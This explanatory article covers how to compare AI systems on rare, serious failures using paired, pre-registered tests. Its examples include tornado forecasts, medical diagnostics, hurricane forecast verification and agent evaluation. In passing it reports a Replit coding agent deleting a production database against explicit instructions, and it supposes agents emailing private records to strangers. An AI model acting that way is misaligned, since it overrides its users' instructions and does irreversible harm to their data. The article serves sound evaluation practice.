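# Comparing AI systems on rare, high-stakes failures with paired, prospectively verified tests

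## What a paired, prospectively verified comparison is

A paired, prospectively verified comparison tests which of several AI systems fails least often when failures are rare but serious. Every system handles the same cases. Before anyone knows the outcomes, the testers decide which systems to include, how to choose the cases and what counts as a failure. Afterwards, they check whether each system failed on each case. A hospital might use this method to choose between two programs that read scans, and a company might use it to decide which AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) it can trust with a live database.

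### What an average score leaves out

Most comparisons of AI systems use an average, such as the share of questions a system answers correctly. Suppose two medical chatbots each answer 99.9% of questions correctly, making ten errors in every 10,000 answers. If three of the first chatbot's ten errors would injure a patient, but only one of the second's would, then the first has three times the rate of serious harm despite having the same accuracy.

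*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the mean success rates that dominate agent testing because they do not distinguish a harmless formatting error from a deleted file. One of its examples is a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database against explicit instructions. The paper combines several measures into one reliability score for each of 15 models but leaves out safety violations, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a good average score.

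Average scores can also rank systems in the wrong order for a particular job. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI weather models with HRES, the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all land forecasts for 2020, every AI model had smaller wind-speed errors than HRES at nearly all forecast ranges, and all but one did better on temperature at most ranges. But when heat, cold or wind broke the local record in the 1979–2017 training data, HRES beat all the AI models at almost every range. People most need warnings of these extremes, but there are too few of them to change an overall score much.

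In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", of which 96.6% were correct. Two months later, as Murphy recounts in *The Finley Affair* (1996), G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Tornadoes occurred on 51 occasions. Finley forecast 28 of them, which left 23 *misses* (dangerous events that the forecaster did not predict), and he raised 72 *false alarms* (predictions of a dangerous event that did not occur). A forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have raised no false alarms but missed all 51 tornadoes.

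### The terms

A *case* is one situation that every system in the comparison must handle, such as a patient with abdominal pain or a customer's request that an agent cancel an order. A *failure* is an error of a kind the testers have declared in advance to be serious enough to count. For an agent with access to company records, deleting the production database would be a failure, but returning the right figures in the wrong format probably would not.

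*Verification* means establishing, after a system has answered, whether it failed on the case. If a program reads a scan as appendicitis and a surgeon removes the appendix, a pathologist can verify the reading by examining the tissue. The measured failure rate can depend heavily on how strict the check is. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, programs that write up the clinical note after a consultation, and the share of notes flagged rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. Comparing two failure rates sensibly requires knowing the definition of failure and the checking procedure behind each.

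A comparison is *prospective* if the testers fix the systems, the cases (or the rule for selecting them) and the scoring rules before anyone knows the outcomes. A hospital tests prospectively if it freezes two sepsis-warning programs in March, runs both silently on every new patient in April, and then looks up who developed sepsis. Medical researchers often use a looser definition. In *Study designs for comparative diagnostic test accuracy*, Yang, Olsen and colleagues (2021) call a study prospective if data collection began after the study did. Even by that definition, only 43 of the 100 published comparisons they examined were clearly prospective; 42 were retrospective and 15 were unclear.

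The *base rate* is the share of cases in ordinary use where the event or failure occurs. If an agent handles a million refund requests a year and pays the wrong person in 200 of them, the base rate of that failure is 0.02%. Tornadoes had a base rate of 1.8% in Finley's data, which is why always predicting no tornado looked so accurate.

In a *paired comparison*, the testers judge every system on the same cases, as when a clinic gives each patient both a CT scan and an ultrasound. A *discordant pair* is a case on which exactly one of two systems fails, such as a patient whose inflamed appendix shows on the CT scan but not on the ultrasound.

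### Ten cases out of 10,000

Take two invented systems, A and B, that each face the same 10,000 cases. After verification the results look like this:

| | B fails | B does not fail | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **A fails** | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| **A does not fail** | 1 | 9,987 | 9,988 |
| **Total** | 4 | 9,996 | 10,000 |

System A fails on 12 cases (0.12%) and System B on 4 (0.04%). A fails three times as often as B, but few readers of a results table would notice the difference between accuracies of 99.88% and 99.96%.

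Only ten cases tell the systems apart: the nine on which A alone fails and the one on which B alone fails. The algebra is short. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets out the comparison of two document-reading systems as a difference for each document, and the same notation works for any case *i*:

Δᵢ = Lᵢ(A) − Lᵢ(B)

The loss L is 1 if the system fails on the case and 0 otherwise. So Δ is +1 on nine cases, −1 on one case, and 0 on the other 9,990, where both systems fail or both succeed. The mean is (9 − 1)/10,000 = 0.0008, or 0.08 percentage points, which is the difference between the failure rates of 0.12% and 0.04%.

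The other 9,990 cases show how rare failure is in absolute terms, and they include three shared failures, whose harm a buyer would not avoid by switching from A to B. But they don't help determine which system is better. For that, the exact McNemar test assesses whether a nine-to-one split among the ten discordant pairs could easily be luck.

The totals alone would not answer it. If A failed 12 times and B failed 4 times, the two systems may have shared no failures, leaving 12 cases where only A failed and 4 where only B did. Or they may have shared all four of B's failures, leaving 8 and 0. The gap is eight cases either way, but 8 to 0 is more lopsided. Medical studies that compare tests rarely report this split. According to *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies*, only 9 of 100 comparative studies printed the table that crosses both tests' results with the true diagnosis.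 Another 81 left it out, and the question did not apply to the other 10 because their design was unclear or not paired.

Which cases are discordant depends on what the testers call a failure. Finley and Gilbert's imaginary forecaster faced the same 2,803 occasions, so their records form a paired comparison, and they differ only on the 100 occasions when Finley forecast a tornado. If every wrong forecast is a failure, Finley alone fails on 72 of these and the constant forecaster alone on 28, so the forecaster who never warns anyone wins. If only a missed tornado is a failure, Finley alone never fails and the constant forecaster alone fails 28 times. (Counting only misses has an obvious hole in it too: someone who forecast a tornado every day would never fail.)

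### Three weaker designs

The simplest alternative is to test each system on its own set of cases, but then a difference between the cases can be mistaken for a difference between the systems. Yang and colleagues give the example of a hospital where patients with severe symptoms tend to get a CT scan and those with milder symptoms an ultrasound. If appendicitis is easier to see in severe cases, CT will look better than it is. Leeflang and Reitsma (2018), in *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions*, found that the problem was widespread. Of 88 reviews of diagnostic tests in the Cochrane Library of medical reviews, 52 addressed a comparative question, but more than two thirds of the studies in those 52 had evaluated only one of the tests of interest. Takwoingi (2016), in *Meta-analytic approaches for summarising and comparing the accuracy of medical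 tests*, found that head-to-head comparisons gave different results from between-study comparisons.

AI testing has the same weakness. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems. Developers' newer models have faced all of them, but older ones have faced only the first 713 or 880, so the raw scores of an old and a new model come from partly different tests. Such differences matter more when failures are concentrated on particular cases, as they were in *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of seven AI systems on 32 difficult patient cases. All seven systems failed on 11 of the cases, and any two systems agreed on 74.4% of verdicts on average, compared with 66.8% if their failures had been independent. A tester who happened to give one system more of those 11 cases would have judged it worse just because of the cases it was given.

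Assigning cases to systems at random removes the systematic part of this error, but chance differences between the sets remain, and the discordant pairs are lost because no case has two results. When failures are rare, the standard deviation of a count is roughly its square root. With separate random sets of 10,000 cases each, the gap between A and B has an expected value of eight failures and a standard deviation of about √(12 + 4) = 4. Pairing cancels the shared failures and reduces the standard deviation to about √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.2. The gain is fairly modest because A and B share few failures. Pairing also halves the number of cases the tester has to find and verify, which may be the bigger advantage when the events are rare.

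Pairing does not make the cases representative. Leeflang and Reitsma warn that patients who undergo two tests may be unusual, for instance because one test left their doctors unsure.

Another shortcut is to run the systems on old cases with known outcomes. This is quick and cheap, but people who know the results can choose cases or rules that favour one system, perhaps unintentionally. The records may also favour one system. Suppose doctors at a hospital that already used system A followed up only the patients whom A flagged. The records would then contain B's misses among those patients but none of A's misses. Language models may also have been trained on the test material, a risk that Truong and Koyejo list as benchmark contamination.

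*Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) gives some indication of the size of the distortion. It analysed 487 studies of medical tests using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Retrospective data collection was associated with a 60% higher ratio (95% confidence interval 10% to 120% higher). This is a correlation across studies, and it concerns the accuracy of single tests. If the inflation were the same for two systems, their ranking would not change, but a retrospective design does not ensure that it is the same. Some retrospective tests are less exposed to the distortion. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used weather from 2018 and 2020, after the models' training period, and picked record-breaking moments by a rule that applied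 everywhere.

A count of reported incidents is the weakest basis for comparison because it lacks a denominator, the number of cases in which an incident could have happened. Twelve reports about A and four about B look like the table above, but if A handled 12 million tasks and B one million, B's rate of reported incidents is four times A's. The incidents that Rabanser and colleagues cite, such as the Replit deletion, show that agents can fail badly in real use, but not which agent does so more often.

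Adding the denominator would fix only part of this, because many failures go unreported. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 chats and found that in 79% of AI failures the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. The share may well be lower for severe failures, since a deleted database is harder to overlook than a wrong answer in a chat. It could also differ between systems, which would make the one with less attentive users seem safer. Tornado counts have a similar problem. US records rely mainly on eyewitnesses and visible damage, so, as *Explaining the trends and variability in the United States tornado records* notes, they may be biased by where people live, and the true number of tornadoes is probably higher than the reported number.

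### Where the parts come from

Recording a forecast before the event and scoring it afterwards is a practice from forecast verification, a field that the argument over Finley's tornado forecasts did much to shape. Murphy dates the first substantial work on verification methods to the decade after Finley's paper. Gilbert wanted to credit a forecaster only for hits beyond those expected by chance. With 100 tornado forecasts and 51 tornadoes in 2,803 occasions, random guessing would produce 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8 hits. Gilbert subtracted these from Finley's 28 hits, and also from the 123 occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed. The resulting ratio is 0.216, far below the 96.6% of Finley's forecasts that were correct. The same year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed taking the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast and subtracting the share of tornado-free occasions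 on which he raised a false alarm, which gives 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523.

Research on diagnostic tests provides the rule that two tests should be compared on the same patients and against the same *reference standard*, the procedure that determines who has the disease. Pairing, or giving every test to every participant, is the normal choice in studies designed to compare tests. Yang and colleagues found it in 79 of the 100 they examined. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that pairing reduces variability because it compares results within one person.

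The method for analyzing the resulting table comes from the statistics of matched pairs. Quinn McNemar introduced McNemar's test in 1947, and *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* still recommends it when both methods have examined the same patients. For AI systems, Truong and Koyejo arrange evaluation results in what they call a response matrix, with a row for each system and a column for each case. A paired comparison of A and B needs complete rows for both systems, and the discordant pairs are the columns where their entries differ.

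## Fixing the test before the outcomes are known

When failures are rare, a few late decisions can change the result. In the invented example, only system A fails on nine cases and only system B fails on one. If the testers find a reason to discard four of A's nine failures after seeing the results, the split becomes five to one, and two equally good systems would produce a split at least that lopsided 22% of the time. The reason might be sound, but nobody can tell whether the testers would have thought of it if the four failures had been B's.

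The remedy is to write the decisions down beforehand and give the document a date that outsiders can check, usually by uploading it to a public repository. Testers who must keep the cases secret can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string of characters computed from its contents. If anyone later alters a case, the file will no longer produce the published string.

### What the plan should fix

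The plan should name the exact version of each system and its settings. For a language model, the settings include the instructions it receives before every case, the tools it can use, the randomness of its answers and any limit on time or length. Testers who leave these open can try five sets of instructions on A and one on B, then report A's best run, which gives A more chances than B to score well by luck.

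The cases can be specified by a list or, if they lie in the future, by a rule such as "every patient admitted in April". Without a list or rule, testers can pick cases that they know one system does badly on. A rule can also depend on the outcome. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested AI weather models on 178 past cyclones whose winds had reached 64 knots, and started each forecast 12 hours before the first recorded wind observation. Nobody could follow that rule during a storm season, because nobody knows in advance which disturbances will become hurricanes. The rule also leaves out every forecast of a cyclone that never formed. The paper describes its test as retrospective, and the test is still informative about how well the models predicted the paths of known storms.

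Testers also need to define failure before they see the outcomes. Suppose six of A's nine lone failures are duplicate payments. A tester who likes A may decide that duplicates aren't serious because customers can send the money back, which changes the ratio of lone failures from 9:1 to 3:1.

The scoring rule determines how testers count failures. An agent that makes the same mistake on 50 orders from one customer has failed 50 times if they count orders, and once if they count customers. Either count is defensible, so testers who choose between them after seeing the results can choose which system wins. They also need a rule for missing results, since a system that crashes on the hardest cases will look safer if they drop those cases.

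The analysis plan names the main comparison and any subgroups. Suppose the testers compare two equally good systems in 20 independent subgroups, with a 5% chance of a spurious difference in each. They have a 64% chance of finding at least one such difference, and without the plan they could present that subgroup as the comparison they had meant to make.

Testers easily forget the last item, the stopping point. If two systems are equally good, each discordant pair is like a fair coin toss. A tester who waits for ten discordant pairs, and declares a winner if at least nine favor the same system, will wrongly declare a winner 2.1% of the time (22 of the 1,024 possible sequences). If the tester also looks after six pairs, and declares a winner then if all six favor the same system, the error rate doubles to 4.3% (44 of the 1,024). Further looks would add to it. A plan can allow early looks, but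 it has to set stricter thresholds to offset the added chance of error.

### Hurricane forecasts in 2025

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) provides the clearest public example. While a tropical cyclone is active in the Atlantic or eastern Pacific, NHC forecasters publish a forecast every six hours of where the storm's centre will be and how strong its winds will be at eight later times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes how NHC checked its 2025 forecasts and those of the computer models its forecasters consult.

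The National Hurricane Center cannot withdraw a forecast after publishing it. When a storm changes unexpectedly, forecasters may issue a special advisory between the regular ones, but they still verify the original forecast. Otherwise they could replace their worst forecasts with better ones made later.

After the season, analysts reconstruct each storm's path and strength in what they call the *best track*. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position, and the intensity error is the difference in maximum wind speed. A forecast counts only if the best track classes the system as a tropical cyclone both at the start of the forecast and at the time the forecast was for. If a model predicts that a storm will last two days longer than it does, its forecasts for those two days are therefore not counted.

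A fair comparison also needs a deadline. The noon run of the main US weather model isn't ready until about 16:00 Universal Time, an hour after NHC publishes its noon forecast. NHC therefore takes the model's 06:00 run and shifts it to match the storm's observed position and strength at noon. Every model then has a version that forecasters could have used in time.

Cangialosi and colleagues compare models only on identical forecast cycles, which they call a *homogeneous* verification. If one model has no forecast for noon on 28 October, the other models' noon forecasts for that day are excluded too. This prevents a model from scoring well because it covered only the easy storms. But a model with many gaps would shrink the sample for all the others, so NHC includes only models that were available at least two-thirds of the time at every lead time.

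Google DeepMind's AI model became available after the season had started. It passed the two-thirds test, but including it removed the first two Atlantic storms and the first five eastern Pacific storms from the comparison. In the eastern Pacific, NHC had 262 12-hour track forecasts to verify, and only 180 (69%) remained in the common set. Gaps in other models' forecasts may account for part of the loss. Even so, a three-quarters threshold might have excluded DeepMind's model, which had the smallest track errors in that basin from 48 hours on. Someone who set the threshold after seeing the scores could have removed the strongest competitor with a rule that sounded reasonable.

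The excluded storms included Erick, the fifth in the eastern Pacific, which strengthened rapidly before it struck southern Mexico. NHC's forecasters badly underestimated that strengthening. Leaving out the early storms hardly changed NHC's average intensity error at 48 hours, which was 10.1 knots over all its forecasts and 10.3 over the common set. But it removed a failure of the kind that a buyer of forecasts would most want to know about, and the comparison cannot show whether DeepMind's model would have done better. These storms are missing because of the model's starting date, which is a less serious problem than if the model had skipped storms that were difficult to forecast.

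This table gives the average errors on the common cases. The first figure in each cell is NHC's and the second is DeepMind's. Track errors are in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km) and wind errors are in knots.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic wind | Eastern Pacific wind |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 20.4 / 19.6 | 18.0 / 18.3 | 6.1 / 7.1 | 5.4 / 6.3 |
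| 24 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 36 | 41.9 / 34.8 | 35.2 / 34.5 | 11.7 / 11.2 | 9.3 / 10.0 |
| 48 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 60 | 62.2 / 50.8 | 46.7 / 42.0 | 14.1 / 13.5 | 10.1 / 12.8 |
| 72 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 96 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 120 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

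NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, well below its long-term average of about 325. Because a forecast counts only if the storm lasts long enough, the Atlantic track comparison shrinks from 193 forecasts at 12 hours to 59 at 120 hours.

DeepMind's Atlantic track errors were smaller than NHC's at every lead time except 120 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues call its short-range advantage slight, which seems a little understated for a gap of 18% at 60 and 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's track error was 27% smaller at 96 hours. NHC forecast wind speed better at every lead time in the eastern Pacific, and the two were close in the Atlantic.

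Which forecast performs best therefore depends on the measure. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett says that over many storms the official forecast beats any individual model. The 2025 track errors are inconsistent with that claim, though the wind errors fit it better. Readers can check such claims because NHC publishes both measures at fixed lead times every year.

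The figures also allow a rough check of the developer's claim, in Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), that the model gives up to an extra day of warning. In the Atlantic, the AI model's 72-hour track error of 66.5 nautical miles was about the same as the 48-hour error of the European Centre's physics-based model (65.2), which supports the claim relative to that model. The gain over NHC's own forecasts at that range was less than half a day.

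From early in the season, NHC's forecasters could consult DeepMind's forecasts while writing their own, so the two columns are not independent. The comparison is between a model and experts who could use that model and several others, and it doesn't measure how well the experts would do alone.

NHC must also meet targets under a federal performance law. For 2025, the targets for Atlantic forecasts 48 hours ahead were a track error of 52 nautical miles and a wind error of 10 knots. NHC missed both, with errors of 53.4 nautical miles and 13.7 knots. But its track error was 9% below its average for the previous five years, so an agency that chose its benchmark afterwards could have reported a success.

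### Average errors and rapid intensification

The wind target failed mainly because of *rapid intensification*, an increase in a storm's maximum winds of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. These episodes are rare but dangerous, because people can go to bed expecting a moderate storm and wake up to a major hurricane. Cangialosi and colleagues count 23 episodes in the Atlantic in 2025, about 10% of the forecasts.

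Those 23 episodes amount to far fewer than 23 separate tests, because a model that misjudges one storm will probably misjudge several of its forecasts in a row. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* lists four hurricanes under this heading: Erin, which gained 75 knots in a day, and Gabrielle, Humberto and Melissa, which gained 50 to 55.

To get a larger sample, NHC pooled Atlantic cases from 2023 to 2025 in which rapid intensification was forecast or observed. Its official forecasts had smaller errors than the models at almost every lead time. They also had the highest *critical success index*, which is the number of correctly forecast episodes divided by the number of episodes that were forecast or observed. This is Gilbert's ratio without the correction for chance, and Finley's tornado forecasts would score 28/123, or 0.23. DeepMind's model was included only in 2025, so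 the pooled results provide little evidence of how it compares with NHC on these storms.

A more direct comparison appeared in August 2026. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, started from AIFS, an AI weather model from the European Centre that follows storm tracks well but badly underestimates their winds. They trained a correction on its errors from 2016 to 2024 and kept 2025 for the test. (A language model, Claude Fable 5, wrote and ran the code under one scientist's direction.) They then compared the corrected model, AIFS-TC, with DeepMind's model and NHC's forecasts on common cases. These are the average wind errors in knots for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific:

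| | AIFS, uncorrected | AIFS-TC | DeepMind | NHC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All cases | 35.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Rapid intensification | 71.1 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 20.1 |

Across all cases, AIFS-TC, DeepMind's model and NHC are practically tied. On rapid intensification, their errors roughly double, and DeepMind's error is 3.7 knots larger than NHC's. The differences between AIFS-TC and the other two are not statistically significant, so these results don't show that the correction has overtaken DeepMind's model on the cases that matter most. The 95% interval for AIFS-TC's error on these cases runs from 14.8 to 29.3 knots, which contains both other figures.

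Allen and colleagues got that interval by resampling whole storms, so that a dozen forecasts of one hurricane didn't count as a dozen independent pieces of evidence. The interval is consistent with a difference of several knots in either direction. Their claim that AIFS-TC is "competitive" is fair, but it doesn't show that the systems are equally good at forecasting rapid intensification. Forecasts from all three systems were also too weak by 19.5 to 23 knots on average, which is the dangerous direction, and this underestimation accounts for nearly all of the error.

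Holding back a year of data protects against some of the same problems as a prospective test, because the model could not learn from the 2025 storms during training. But the authors already knew how the season had gone when they chose the measures and the comparison systems. Hindsight can also enter through the inputs, which cannot happen with a forecast published during the storm. Their main results use best-track positions and wind speeds as starting points, and analysts settle these only after a storm. When the authors substituted the estimates available in real time, the error rose by at most 0.3 knots.

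### The 2026 season

The 2026 results are still preliminary and come mostly from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, who compiled errors for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September, DeepMind's track errors were smaller than NHC's by as much as 30% at five days. Their intensity errors were about the same. HCCA, a blend of models that NHC weights by past performance and corrects for known biases, had the smallest intensity errors. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) cites updated figures from Franklin showing that DeepMind still had smaller track errors than NHC in mid-October.

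Most of the public attention went to one storm, Hurricane Isaias. Conventional models at first forecast that it would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). The storm came ashore in the western Panhandle on 9 October. But Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) reports that NHC's director, Michael Brennan, said his forecasters' estimates of its intensity were 20% to 40% more accurate than DeepMind's. He also said the model had done poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the Pacific. The model can therefore look better or worse depending on which storm or measure a writer picks. Hogsett says in the Q&A that NHC doesn't like to judge a new tool by one success or failure.

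The Atlantic had ten named storms in 2026, but only one, Isaias, became a hurricane, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026). The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms, ten of them hurricanes. Almost all of the season's evidence about strong storms therefore comes from the Pacific, and the results might not apply to the Atlantic, since the systems ranked differently in the two basins at some lead times in the 2025 table.

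The systems changed between the seasons too. NHC added DeepMind's model to some of its blended forecasts in 2026, as its operations chief, Dan Brown, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Those blends should improve when DeepMind's forecasts do, so their scores are no longer separate benchmarks. Lowry also mentions upgrades to DeepMind's model since its first season. Pooling the 2025 and 2026 results under the name "DeepMind" may therefore average over different systems.

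A fixed scoring rule can miss useful qualities of a forecast, such as consistency. For Hurricane Lowell, DeepMind's model had much smaller average track errors than NHC, but its successive forecasts jumped around while NHC's moved steadily east. Local 10 reports that Franklin thought NHC had found the right track sooner and with steadier timing. Officials planning an evacuation may prefer the steadier forecast even if its average error is larger. Analysts who agree can add a measure of consistency to next year's rules, but it would be unwise to declare NHC the winner on Lowell by a standard adopted after the storm.

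### Language models and agents

In a test of a language model, the outcome is the system's own behaviour. A tester can produce it in seconds, read it, and produce it again, which is impossible with a hurricane. "Before the outcomes are known" must therefore mean before anyone runs the systems on the test cases, or at the latest before anyone who can still change the plan reads the outputs.

Rerunning only the failed cases could hide rare failures. Suppose A had only a one-in-ten chance of failing each of the 12 cases it failed. If the testers suspect a glitch, rerun just those 12 and keep the new results, about 11 will pass, and A will appear to have failed about once in 10,000 cases. The plan has to state how many times each system attempts each case and which attempts count.

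Test questions for a language model can easily be in its training data, whereas a weather model can't have trained on a storm that hasn't formed yet. To keep test cases out of the training data, testers can write new ones after the systems' training has ended, or register a rule that admits future ones, such as every refund request a company receives next month. Future cases are the stronger choice because the testers can't try them out beforehand. A set of cases can serve as an unseen test only once. If the systems run on their providers' computers, the providers receive every case during the first test and could use them in later training.

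For agents, a test case includes the environment the agent acts in. If system A books a flight on Monday and the airline changes its website before system B tries on Tuesday, they haven't faced the same case. Testers can avoid this by giving each system an identical copy of the files, mailbox and web pages, and by resetting everything between runs. If the agent talks to a simulated customer, they should also keep that customer the same for both systems, including the model that plays the customer.

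Failure is harder to define for an agent than for a wind forecast. As the AI scribes showed, reviewers can reach very different failure rates by changing their standard. They should write their *rubric*, the standard for judging outputs, before they read any outputs from the test. But agents fail in ways that nobody predicts, and a rubric written without seeing any outputs might penalize deleting a database but not emailing one to a stranger. A sensible compromise is to try the rubric on a separate batch of cases, revise it, freeze it, and leave that batch out of the results. The rubric can also include a general clause, such as "any irreversible action the user did not authorize", for reviewers to apply without knowing which system they are judging.

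*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase procedure for this kind of planning: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, before collecting data, the evaluators upload their plan to a repository that records the time. At the end of the sixth, they add a final report that lists and explains every departure from the plan. Carro and colleagues worry particularly that companies testing their own products can report only the flattering benchmarks, or include rival systems only when the comparison is favourable. Registration lets readers check the published results against the original plan.

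The protocol is meant for many kinds of evaluation, and it allows evaluators to adjust the analysis plan after a first look at the data if they document the change. This flexibility makes sense for exploring how a model behaves, but it is a poor fit for comparing systems on rare failures. In a paired comparison with ten discordant pairs, a first look is enough to see which adjustment would favour which system. Testers comparing A and B would do better to keep the registered analysis as the main result and separately report any analyses they thought of later.

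There is also little evidence yet of how well the protocol works in practice. Carro and colleagues point out that registration tends to reduce false positives in other sciences. They demonstrate their protocol with five existing evaluations, rewritten to fit it, and one hypothetical evaluation, but they do not test whether registering a plan beforehand would have changed the results.

A registered plan can also fail because one of the systems changes. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can change the model without changing its name. Suppose the 10,000 cases take several weeks, and A's provider updates the model after the first 6,000. Ten of A's 12 failures come before the update and two after it, so the failure rate falls from 0.17% to 0.05%. If the update caused the drop, the overall rate of 0.12% describes neither version. But if the update made no difference, two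 or fewer of the 12 failures would still fall in the last 4,000 cases about 8% of the time. The data therefore can't settle whether to count only the new version, as A's supporters will want, or all 10,000 cases, as B's will.

Testers can reduce the risk by using a dated version that the provider has promised not to change, and by recording any version label returned with each answer. They can also run every system on a case at about the same time, so that the pairs before and after an update are complete. Repeating a few fixed cases every day may reveal a shift in style or accuracy, but it is nearly useless for detecting a change in rare failures. At a failure rate of 0.12%, a daily set of 100 cases would show no failures on 89% of days. The plan should therefore include a rule for handling updates. The strictest rule is to treat the updated model as a new system and start again. It takes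 less work to report the two periods separately and name in advance which of them decides the comparison.

### What registration cannot prevent

Testers can run a comparison first and register the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues call this "post-registration" and argue that public registration discourages it, because reviewers may demand changes to the plan that the finished study wouldn't match. This deters testers only if someone reviews the plan. Testing language models is also more tempting to post-register than testing drugs or forecasting hurricanes, since a tester can finish a secret trial run in an afternoon. Using cases that don't exist yet offers better protection, as does having an outside party release the cases only after the plan is public.

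Evaluators can still publish selectively after registering their plans. *PREP-Eval* allows them to keep a registered plan private, so a company could register ten comparisons, lose nine, and publish only the tenth, with a valid time stamp. A public list of every registered comparison, including abandoned ones, would expose this.

Registration constrains only the testers, so a developer can still train a system on cases that closely resemble the test, or recognize the testers' account and serve it a more cautious version than other customers get. Testers can make themselves harder to recognize by using ordinary accounts, but they may need the developer's help to get a stable version of the system.

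A plan dated before the outcomes are known can still be flawed. If its definition of failure leaves out emailing private records to strangers, testers who follow the plan will count zero such failures for both systems, even if some occur. Departing from the plan may then be right, and readers will have to judge the reasons. A plan also can't increase the number of rare events. Even if NHC had registered every detail of its 2026 verification in May, it would still have had only one Atlantic hurricane to check its forecasts against.

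## Choosing rare cases without favouring a system

In the invented example, the testers had to verify 10,000 cases to find ten on which A and B differed. They could save work by collecting cases where failure is more likely, which is safe if they record how they sampled. Collecting cases that some system has already failed would also save work, but it can make the better system look worse.

### Cases from ordinary use

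The simplest approach is to use every case that arrives in a given period, or a random sample of them. Before releasing its language model GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI tested it on a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations. The company removed the last reply from each conversation, which the older GPT-5.5 had written, and had Sol write a new one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from Sol would break the company's harassment policy.

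At that rate, testers need about 1.2 million replies to find 100 violations. People can't read that many, so OpenAI has a program label them and warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

OpenAI's random sample left out conversations with images and conversations from users who had not agreed to let the company use their data, so the 8.6 applies only to the remaining traffic. GPT-5.5 also wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, and users might have responded differently to Sol. To keep the comparison fair, OpenAI had both models write new final replies and compared those.

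### Enriched samples

An *enriched sample* deliberately contains more rare events than ordinary use does. Suppose a company receives a million refund requests a year, and 10,000 of them are risky because they ask for a large payment to a new bank account. The testers draw half of the risky requests and one in 200 of the others, and run two agents on all of them:

| | Requests in a year | Requests tested | A fails | B fails |
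|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Risky | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 60 |
| Other | 990,000 | 4,950 | 1 | 0 |

A fails 51 times in the test and B 60 times, but A's estimated failure rate in ordinary use is higher. Each risky request in the test represents two in ordinary use, and each of the others represents 200. Fifty of A's failures and all 60 of B's are on risky requests, so A would fail about 50 × 2 + 1 × 200 = 300 times a year, and B about 60 × 2 = 120 times. The estimated failure rates are 0.03% for A and 0.012% for B, compared with 0.5% and 0.6% in the test.

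In general, if πᵢ is the chance that case *i* had of entering the test, N is the number of cases in ordinary use, and Lᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ Lᵢ/πᵢ

To calculate the difference between two systems, testers can replace Lᵢ with Δᵢ, the difference between their losses on case i. In this example, the overall difference is 180 failures per million requests, or 0.018 percentage points.

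However, the reversal depends on a single request. If the testers had drawn a different one, A's estimate would have been 100 failures a year, and A would have beaten B. Enrichment gives the testers plenty of evidence about risky requests but very little about the rest. Reporting the two groups separately as well would help, since a buyer may care mainly about large payments.

The calculation works only if the testers know the sampling rates and every case had some chance of selection. If they skip all requests written in Polish, weighting cannot correct for the omission. The testers should also sort requests by information available before either agent runs.

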